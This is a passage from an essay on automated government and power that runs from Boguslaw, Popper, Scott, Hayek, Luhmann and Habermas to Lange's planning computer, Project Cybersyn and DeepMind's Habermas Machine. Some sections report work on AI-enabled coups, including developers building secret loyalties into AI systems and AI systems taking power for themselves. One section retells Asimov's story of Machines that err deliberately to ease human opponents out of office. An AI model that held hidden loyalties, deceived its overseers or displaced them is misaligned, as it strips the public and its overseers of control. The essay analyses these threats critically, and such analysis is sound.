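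This stretches the ordinary meaning of "force", since a badly designed form is not much like physical coercion. But it explains how people can lose options when nobody has threatened them, and why the loss is hard to contest. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but she may not know that somebody decided how many boxes to put on the form.

Designers have less power over their employers. If a minister notices that the form is losing her votes, she can order a third box. Designers mostly have power over matters that no one else examines, and the minister or owner can decide what to examine. Boguslaw thought the greatest danger was that people who set out to master nature would gain a new way to control other people.

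### Two claims about elites

Critics of automation make two claims about elites that are easily confused. The hidden-rulers claim is that automation hides the power of the people who design, own or instruct the system. The displacement claim is that automation takes power away from these people as well as from everyone else. If the hidden-rulers claim is right, the public needs to find and restrain these people, but doing so would achieve little if the machines have displaced them too.

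Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a strong case that AI could concentrate power in a few human hands. Their 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to fight and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a very small group, or even one person, might not need anyone else's consent.

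"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three conditions that would make a coup more likely. First, leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them, such as military robots that obey only the head of state. Second, a developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and the loyalty could spread if those systems helped build later ones. Third, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning strategy or breaking into computers. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts test for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems.

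Secret loyalty is the clearest example of hidden rule, because the public would think the machine was neutral while it served its developer. An army of robots that openly obeys a president is not an example, since its loyalty is public. The argument is also about future systems and rests on the assumption that they will do what their masters want. If they don't, a coup could go wrong for the people who started it.

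In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore follows the use of mechanised data in politics from the late 1950s to today, according to an interview by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* describes her as interested in who gave the robot overlords their power, which stories about them leave out. She doesn't object to campaigns using good tools, but she thinks it is a slippery slope from talking to constituents to extracting data from machines.

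Jill Lepore's *If Then* (2020) describes an early example, the Simulmatics Corporation, which sorted American voters into 480 types, simulated how they would react to various issues, and sold its reports to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign in 1960. It isn't clear that the reports made much difference, but human strategists commissioned them and could ignore them.

Lepore's new book seems to support both the hidden-rulers claim and the displacement claim. According to Penguin's description, she argues that people and ideas, rather than machines, drive history, and that the artificial state's architects took their ideas from science fiction and had no theory of governance. That fits the hidden-rulers claim. But Porchlight Books, a bookseller, quotes her calling the same state "government without consent, even government without humans", which sounds like displacement. *Rule by automation*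 (Szalai, 2026), a review of the book, quotes her asking what humans "mean and intend" in abandoning constitutional democracy.

These statements are consistent if people built a system that they no longer run, so knowing who built it doesn't tell us who controls it now. Lepore also argues that people can dismantle the artificial state, as they dismantled feudalism and slavery. If she is right, it has not displaced people permanently. But feudal lords and slave owners depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and a fully automated state might not need that labour.

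Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" shows machines displacing human rulers. Four Machines manage the world economy, and the head of the world government investigates small errors in their work. He learns that the Machines made the errors deliberately, to ease their human opponents out of influential jobs. He keeps his title but can do nothing about what the Machines are doing. The critic Peter Fitting notes that the story presents the Machines' complete control of the economy as necessary and good.

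Outside fiction, the best reason to believe the displacement claim is that premises 3 and 4 of the argument against automated government apply to elites too. A minister who can't assess a system or do without it is in much the same position as her voters. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push company owners into relying on machines whether they want to or not. Owners already lose control of programs occasionally. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Staff were able to stop it, however, so this was an accident and not an example of displacement.

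### What evidence would tell the claims apart

We can't tell which claim is true just by asking who benefits. A program might keep making its owners rich because somebody gave it that goal years ago, even if they could no longer change it.

Cases where the owners want one thing and the system does another would be more informative. Suppose a minister orders a benefits system to pay pensioners more. If the payments rise the next month, she probably controls it. If they never rise, and every adviser who tells her the increase is impossible got his figures from the system, the displacement claim looks much stronger.

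One reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* describes an extreme version of this test. If AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed power to that person, it would be evidence that they did what people told them. The reader also thinks a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them and couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check.

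A single handover would be weak evidence, since a system might hand over power that it could take back at any time. Investigators would need to look at many conflicts, including some where the system had a lot to lose, using records that the system didn't produce. They could also check whether its goals change when a company changes owners, and whether powerful people can get exemptions. If a minister's relatives never face a fraud check, somebody is probably giving the system instructions. There may be nobody instructing it if the relatives suffer the same false accusations as everyone else and the minister can't help them.

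By these tests, the benefits scandals in Australia and the Netherlands support at least a version of the hidden-rulers claim. Officials chose the rules, ministers defended them, and the governments ended both schemes under pressure. The software made it harder to see who was responsible, but it didn't take power from the people in charge. No case yet shows machines displacing a country's elite.

The two claims could also become true one after the other. A small group might use machines to escape its dependence on other people, and then come to depend on the machines. Both claims could also be false of a particular system because the public has kept control of it. Investigators should therefore test what happens when voters want a change, as well as when ministers or owners do.

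### Popper and James C. Scott on grand plans

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) argues against what he called utopian engineering, which begins with a blueprint for a whole society. He preferred piecemeal engineering, which deals with the worst evils one at a time. People can often agree that hunger is bad even when they can't agree on the ideal society, and a small reform is easier to undo.

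Popper argued that rebuilding a whole society hurts many people, so the planners have to ignore most complaints, including those that would have shown the plan was failing. Even a benevolent dictator would find it hard to learn whether his measures had worked, because people are afraid to criticise him. The work will also outlast him, and his successors may have different ideals. If planners change everything at once, they can't tell which change had which effect.

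A machine might avoid some of these problems. It wouldn't grow old, it needn't punish its critics, and it could try a policy in ten towns before applying it to a thousand. But if it did this, and dropped the policies that people disliked, it would be doing piecemeal engineering. Popper's argument is therefore an objection to a method, whether a human or a machine uses it. His point about successors may apply even more strongly to a machine, since a program that runs indefinitely could still be working towards its designers' ideals after everyone else had given them up.

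In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes several plans that ended in disaster. In one, German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted forests that were easy to count and harvest, so they cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species, often spruce, in rows. The first generation of trees did very well, but the second often did much worse. This was partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil healthy, none of which had appeared in their accounts.

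Scott thought the worst disasters needed four things together: the state simplifies society so that officials can record and manage it, its planners have great confidence in science and technology, the state is willing to use force, and people are too weak to resist. He called the planners' confidence high modernism. He also stressed the practical knowledge that people acquire by doing a job for years and can't fully write down. For example, a farmer may know from the feel of the soil when to plant.

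A modern program could record every tree and beetle in a forest, so it wouldn't need to simplify as much as the foresters did. But the foresters also changed the forest to match their records. A benefits agency could do something similar without meaning to, if people turned down irregular work because the form had no box for it. Automation could also help bring about Scott's fourth condition, because people who depend on a system for food are in a poor position to resist it.

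Scott mostly chose schemes that failed, so we can't judge from his book how often large plans fail. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox covered much of the world and had wiped out the disease by 1980. But the campaign also supports part of Scott's case. It began with mass vaccination, until a vaccine shortage in Nigeria led workers to try finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. This worked better, and the campaign adopted it elsewhere. Large plans seem to do better when local workers can change them.

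### Criticism, ownership and democratic design

One reply to Popper and Scott is that many utopias aren't plans. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) attacks the England of his day, where landowners were driving farmers off the land to make room for sheep. His imaginary island has slaves and wars, and it isn't clear that he wanted anyone to build it. When Morris answered Bellamy's novel with one of his own, the two men were arguing about how people should live. A society needs such arguments to revise its goals. But this reply works much better for novels and poems than for the *Technocracy Study Course*, which was meant to be carried out.

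Another reply is that elites already rule without automation. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels studied Germany's Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy, and found that a small group of officials ran it. He concluded that every large organisation ends up this way and called this the iron law of oligarchy. "Law" is too strong, since members sometimes remove their leaders. Still, it is fairer to compare automated government with existing democracies than with a perfect one. The more relevant difference is that today's elites depend on clerks, soldiers and voters who can refuse to cooperate, and Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI will end this dependence.

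People could also put automated systems under public ownership. Engels doubted that this was enough, writing that when a capitalist state takes over the railways, the workers remain wage-workers and the state becomes the "national capitalist". Governments ran the schemes behind both benefits scandals, and claimants still had no say over them. Besides public ownership, people need a way to set the system's goals and make sure it follows them.

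The philosopher Andrew Feenberg proposes to change the design process. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argues that engineering usually leaves several workable designs, and that the choice between them reflects whose interests counted. So people who had no part in the choice can demand a different one.

Feenberg's examples are encouraging. In the 1980s, the French telephone company gave millions of households a small terminal called the Minitel for looking up information. Users were more interested in messaging each other, which became one of the terminal's most popular uses. In the United States, people with AIDS persuaded doctors and regulators to give them earlier access to experimental drugs and some influence over how researchers ran trials.

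These users changed important systems that experts had designed without them. But the telephone company still owned the Minitel network and made money from the messages, so it had little reason to object. The AIDS activists could protest in the streets and talk to journalists. Neither group had to change a system that also controlled its food supply or its news.

Democratic design is a good answer to Boguslaw's worry about hidden choices. If people with irregular jobs had helped design the benefits form, one of them would probably have asked for a third box. Democratic design is a weaker answer to Davidson and his co-authors, because a developer could let the public help with every visible part of a system and still give it a secret loyalty. Outside experts would have to check for secret loyalties separately.

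### Whether a utopian origin counts against a plan

An idea's origin in a utopia is not a reason to reject it. Owen's school for infants was part of his scheme to reform human character, and few people today would object to nursery schools for that reason. Bellamy's equal shares and Wells's tests for officials also deserve to be judged on their merits.

A utopian origin can be a reason to look for particular gaps, though. A utopian writer can decide that everyone is happy with the arrangement, so she may not explain what happens when people disagree or how they could abandon it. A ministry that copied Wells's plan would have to ask how people outside the samurai could remove them, and one that copied the technocrats' plan would find that the public had no means of removing anyone.

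A plan can have the same gaps without any utopian origin. Robodebt promised no ideal society and had no visionary founder.

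## Whether society was ever under rational control, and whether machines could supply it

The people who planned these utopias assumed that somebody could steer a whole society. If nobody can, people who hand decisions to machines have no rational control over society to give up. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave two of the best-known arguments that modern societies run without anyone steering them. Other writers have concluded, more hopefully, that computers could give societies a kind of control they never had.

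### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants that if one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic. He then argues that no mind can be in this position:

1. Knowledge of what people want and what they have is scattered among all of them, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory.
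2. Experts could collect the scientific part of it, but much of the rest concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper may know which vessel is about to sail half-empty.
3. Statistics leave out this kind of knowledge, because officials who compile them have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.
4. Circumstances change every day, so the people who know about a change first should decide how to respond.
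5. Those people also need to fit their decisions in with everyone else's, and prices tell them enough to do so.

Hayek gave the example of tin, whose price rises if a mine closes or someone invents a new use for it. A company that makes cans then uses less tin, and the makers of substitutes produce more. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

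Hayek thought the real problem was how to "dispense with the need of conscious control", which is almost the reverse of Marx's hope that the associated producers would stop being ruled by a blind force. Prices leave the decision with the can maker, who knows his own factory. Automated government also dispenses with conscious control, but a program that sent every factory its orders would be much more like the central planning board Hayek was attacking.

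Hayek's argument is strong against directing an entire economy in detail, but much weaker against the idea that people can choose some goals together. The can maker learns from the price that tin is scarce, but not that the mine has poisoned a river, unless somebody has to pay for the damage. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices cannot deal with some harms, such as factory smoke and deforestation, and that governments need other remedies.

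### Luhmann on a society with no centre

In *Globalization or World Society?*, Luhmann (1997) argues that modern society has no top or centre and cannot control itself. Rank held older societies together, he says, so people who wanted change knew whom they had to persuade or overthrow. Modern society consists of specialised systems such as politics, the economy, law and science, each working by its own standards.

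Suppose that biologists find that a pesticide kills bees. Other biologists ask whether the finding is true, the manufacturer wants to know what it will cost, a judge wants to know who is liable, and a politician wonders how farmers will vote. Luhmann argues that no office stands above all these people with a view of the whole problem. Science, the economy, law and politics each work out causes and effects from their own position, so nobody can plan for society from a central and therefore "objective" point of view.

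The systems also create problems for one another, and nobody chose the combined result. Luhmann mentions that physicists made the atomic bomb possible, that modern medicine has changed populations, and that constitutional courts now settle questions that politicians used to decide.

If Luhmann is right that modern society has no centre, a machine governor might not control society either. A program that ran the economy perfectly could still fail to predict a scientific discovery or a religious revival. It would have to run all of society's systems at once, including science and religion, to become that centre.

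But a society without a centre can still have some control. Holmes and Larmore's *Translators' Introduction* to an earlier volume of Luhmann's essays points out that he never claimed governments had become less powerful. A government that can't direct science can still ban a pesticide. Governments also created some of the limits on their own power. Many chose to let money move freely across borders, for example, and then found large companies harder to tax.

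### Habermas's answer

Jürgen Habermas and Luhmann debated from the early 1970s until Luhmann died in 1998. Kjaer (2021), in *Systèmes en contexte*, argues that their positions moved closer together over the last two decades of the debate.

Habermas's most famous reply addresses an earlier theory of Luhmann's that was almost the opposite of the later one. According to *Legitimation Crisis* (Habermas, 1976), Luhmann then thought that the state administration was the control centre of complex societies. His ideal administration was rather like a machine governor, but staffed by civil servants, who had to be shielded from political parties and the public to plan well. Luhmann thought that asking everybody to take an intensive part in decisions would mostly frustrate them, because every decision rules out far more possibilities than it accepts.

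Habermas replied that real administrations fall well short of this. They tend to react to crises, and depend on an economy they don't direct and on public attitudes they can't create at will. Luhmann blamed bad planning on too much political interference, but the political scientist Frieder Naschold thought officials were already too independent of the public. His colleague Fritz Scharpf argued that even without vested interests, officials who tried to coordinate everything at once would soon be overwhelmed and achieve nothing.

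Habermas admitted that genuine public participation probably makes planning harder. He thought it might still be worthwhile, since central planners would soon reach their own limits. He argued that we ultimately have to ask whether we *should* give up shaping society through discussion because it is complicated. Anyone who tries to settle that question by exchanging reasons has already sided with discussion.

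This is a good answer to someone who wants to shut the public out, but it doesn't show that public discussion can steer anything. By 1980 Luhmann had also dropped the idea of a control centre, writing in his *Author's Preface* to the same volume of essays that no single part of society has primacy. Habermas needed a different reply to this, and in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he based it on law. Citizens discuss a problem in ordinary language, a parliament turns their conclusions into law, and the law then reaches companies and hospitals in a form they can't ignore. For example, the threat of a large fine can influence a manufacturer that has no interest in protecting bees.

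In Habermas's account, citizens influence the economy and the administration without running either. He, too, gave up on total control, but he kept a kind of partial control that is hard to explain with Luhmann's theory.

### Steering without prediction

Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, claimed in a 2016 book that no society can ever be under rational human control, because no society can predict its own development for long. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen (2019) criticises this book and Kaczynski's earlier manifesto, mainly for their ethical assumptions, but agrees that controlling a society requires predicting its development.

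But control needs less prediction than this suggests. A sailor can hold a course without predicting every gust of wind, by correcting the boat whenever it drifts. A society can pursue a goal the same way if people notice when they are missing it and can still do something about it.

The best example is probably the protection of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, far more than anyone had predicted. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

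They then tightened the goal as the evidence of ozone loss got worse. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals covered by the treaty. In 2022 an international panel of scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

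The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Hayek's and Luhmann's arguments are both compatible with this success. Governments set the limit but left companies to find ways of meeting it. American producers could trade their allowances, and some electronics companies discovered that they could clean their circuit boards without CFCs or skip the cleaning altogether. Scientists, diplomats, companies and customs officials each did their own part, and no central office ran the process.

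It was a fairly easy case, however, because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to restrict them too. Governments also agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

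Most citizens had little to do with the Montreal Protocol beyond voting and, in some countries, refusing to buy spray cans. People's control was therefore partial in two ways, since it covered only some goals and only some people took much part in setting them. Even this partial control is enough to answer the claim that there is nothing to surrender, because people would lose a great deal if they gave up the ability to act like this again, even if they had never controlled society as a whole.

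### Whether it matters that people can refuse

People already live under markets and bureaucracies that take little notice of what any one person wants. The obvious difference between these institutions and machines is that people staff the institutions and can refuse to do what they are told.

In 1938 Switzerland closed its border to Jewish refugees from Austria. Paul Grüninger, a police captain in St Gallen, let in hundreds of them, perhaps thousands, and falsified their papers to show they had arrived before the closure. He lost his job and his pension. A program that checked dates of entry would have turned those refugees away.

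But Grüninger is famous because most officials in his position obeyed. Markets also limit the freedom to refuse, because a factory owner who won't cut wages may lose his business to one who will. And people can refuse for bad reasons. After the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many Southern officials obstructed the decision for years. Human staff can therefore block a society's good goals as well as its bad ones.

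Engineers could also build a machine to refuse certain orders, but they would have to choose those orders in advance, whereas Grüninger decided after meeting the refugees. This difference hardly matters for routine decisions like renewing a driving licence, but it is very important when a government does something the machine's designers never imagined or would have supported.

### Lange's computer

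The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could control an economy better than markets do. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that socialist planners couldn't calculate rationally without market prices for things like land and machinery. Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem, but replied in 1936 that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up.

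In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, Lange gave a shorter answer to Hayek, which was that planners could put the equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He also thought that markets had never been good at planning a country's growth over decades and that computers could do it.

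A tiny economy shows what such equations look like. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. People want 90 tonnes of steel and 45 units of electricity for their own use. If *x* is total steel and *y* is total electricity:

- *x* = 90 + 0.2*y*
- *y* = 45 + 0.5*x*

The solution is *x* = 110 and *y* = 100. A real economy has millions of products, but making each one directly requires only a few others, and modern computers can solve very large systems of such equations. Lange was basically right that the arithmetic would stop being the main obstacle.

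The obstacle is finding numbers like 0.5. Suppose the steelworks has an ageing furnace and needs 0.7 units of electricity per tonne. If it makes 110 tonnes, it will use 77 units, and people want another 45. The country then needs 122 units and has only 100, so there are power cuts even though the computer solved the equations correctly.

Lange's critics say planners can't collect all these numbers because much knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't fully put it into words. The steelworker may know from the sound of the furnace that something is wrong. They also say some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade and compete. People don't know what they would give up for a better phone until they see one and have to pay for it, and nobody knows whether a new design will work until a company tries it. Hayek had already written in 1945 of a process by which people constantly communicate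 and acquire knowledge, and he later called competition a "discovery procedure".

Computers have weakened the argument about tacit knowledge. A sensor can record the sound of a furnace, and a program can learn which sounds come before a breakdown. A shipping database can list each half-empty vessel, so planners no longer need to lump them together as Hayek's statisticians did. But a factory manager may still hide some capacity to get an easier target, as Soviet managers often did, and better sensors catch only some of this.

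The argument that exchange creates knowledge has held up better. A planning program could run its own auctions and let people start new businesses, but it would then be relying on the kind of process Hayek recommended. Perhaps the best system would mix planning and markets, with a computer planning the electricity grid and people still choosing their own phones.

Even if Lange's computer worked, it would give control to whoever decided what the economy should produce. In the example, somebody had to enter 90 and 45. A planning office could choose those numbers without asking anyone, and the country would then have a well-planned economy that its people didn't control.

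### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried something more modest. Salvador Allende's socialist government took office in 1970 and soon took control of well over a hundred companies, which it struggled to manage. In 1971 it invited the cybernetician Stafford Beer to help. The historian Eden Medina describes the resulting project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

Cybersyn had four parts. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone-style lines, connected factories with government offices in Santiago. A program called Cyberstride checked figures such as output and absenteeism for unusual changes. Another program, CHECO, simulated the Chilean economy to test policies. The fourth part was an operations room with seven swivel chairs, where officials were supposed to meet and use buttons in the armrests to change the wall displays.

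Beer wanted to avoid central control of every detail. If Cyberstride detected a problem, the factory would have some time to fix it before the program alerted anyone higher up. This was partly an answer to Hayek, since the people on the spot would deal with most problems themselves.

The project had its biggest success in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and threatened to cut off supplies of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. They sent around 2,000 messages a day, which helped the government keep essential supplies moving. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, so the network was not solely responsible for ending it.

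The strike tested the telex machines and the people using them, but hardly tested automated planning, since neither Cyberstride nor CHECO ran the response. It also complicates the idea that being able to refuse protects people from their rulers, because the truck owners refused and the network helped the government work around them. Whether that counts as a gain in rational control depends on whether we think Allende, who had won about 36 per cent of the vote, was acting for the Chilean people.

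The rest of Cybersyn never worked as planned. Data often arrived late, and by May 1973 only about a quarter of the state's companies had joined the system, even in part. The government never used CHECO to make policy. The operations room remained a prototype, and designers drew many of its futuristic displays by hand. Engineers were supposed to consult workers when they modelled each factory, but they mostly talked to managers. The military seized power on 11 September 1973 and abandoned the project.

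Beer also proposed giving citizens a dial to show how happy they were while politicians spoke on television. The government never adopted it. Politicians would have learned from it that people were unhappy but not why, and people could not have used it to suggest alternatives.

We can't tell from Cybersyn whether computers could run an economy, because it was unfinished at the time of the coup and operated during a severe political and economic crisis. But Chile used a simple network to respond to a crisis faster than it could have before, and people made all the decisions.

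### The Habermas Machine

More recently, researchers have tried to use machines to help people work out what they want. The most prominent experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so their results are out of date as evidence of what AI can do.

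People in small groups, usually of about five, each wrote their opinion on a question about British politics. The system drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view. It then predicted how each person would rank the drafts and used these predictions to simulate an election. The group saw the winning statement, each member wrote a criticism of it, and the system produced a revised version.

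The studies involved 5,734 people. In one, a participant acting as mediator also wrote a statement for the group, and people preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Independent judges rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms while reflecting the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

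These results are encouraging, but the test was limited. The human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training. The participants never spoke to each other, although the system is named after Habermas, who thought people should question each other's reasons directly. The machine also didn't check whether their opinions rested on true claims. Greater agreement isn't always an improvement, since a group can agree on a bad policy.

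Later projects have involved far more people. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county joined an online discussion of the area's future. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to summarise the results for local leaders. No town meeting could handle so many contributions, so machines can clearly help large groups hold a public discussion. It is less clear that the discussion changed residents' minds or helped them understand each other better.

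### Finding a view and binding people to it

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, support such tools as long as people use them to discover what they think, but object to treating the results as binding decisions. They say a summary of public opinion should work like a compass, which helps travellers choose a direction, and never like a fixed marker that prescribes the route.

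Their main reason is that no collective will exists independently of the methods used to measure it. Every method assumes something about what makes a view representative. Pollsters assume that a small random sample can represent everyone. Some newer systems, such as the discussion platform Polis, identify statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree.

Suppose, for example, that 60 farmers and 40 birdwatchers consider two statements about a river. Statement A appeals to 58 farmers and 2 birdwatchers, and statement B appeals to 30 farmers and 25 birdwatchers. A simple count would rank A first, by 60 to 55. A system that looks for support in both groups would rank B first, because half the farmers and more than half the birdwatchers like it, whereas almost no birdwatchers like A. Both methods are reasonable, and neither shows what the hundred people "really" want.

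Elections don't reveal a single collective will either, since different voting rules can produce different winners, yet we treat their results as binding. So the lack of a collective will can't be the whole reason for refusing to bind people to a machine's summary. A better reason is that voters make a choice in an election, while the Habermas Machine's internal election counts predicted votes. If its result were law, people would be subject to a forecast of their own opinions. Revel and Pénigaud mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who should run the country, so nobody votes, even if the computer is always right.

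A summary can also become binding without anyone deciding that it should. Revel and Pénigaud worry that people will rely on these tools too much and mistake their output for the public's actual judgement. A council might say it has to close a library because the system found that residents wanted it closed. Councillors could also use the summary to justify a decision they had already made.

A fairly simple procedure could keep the tool and avoid the forecast. A machine could draft a statement, publish the opinions it left out, and let people amend the draft or write a rival one. They would then vote on the versions themselves. If they chose the machine's draft, it would bind them because they had voted for it, and they could vote again if they changed their minds.
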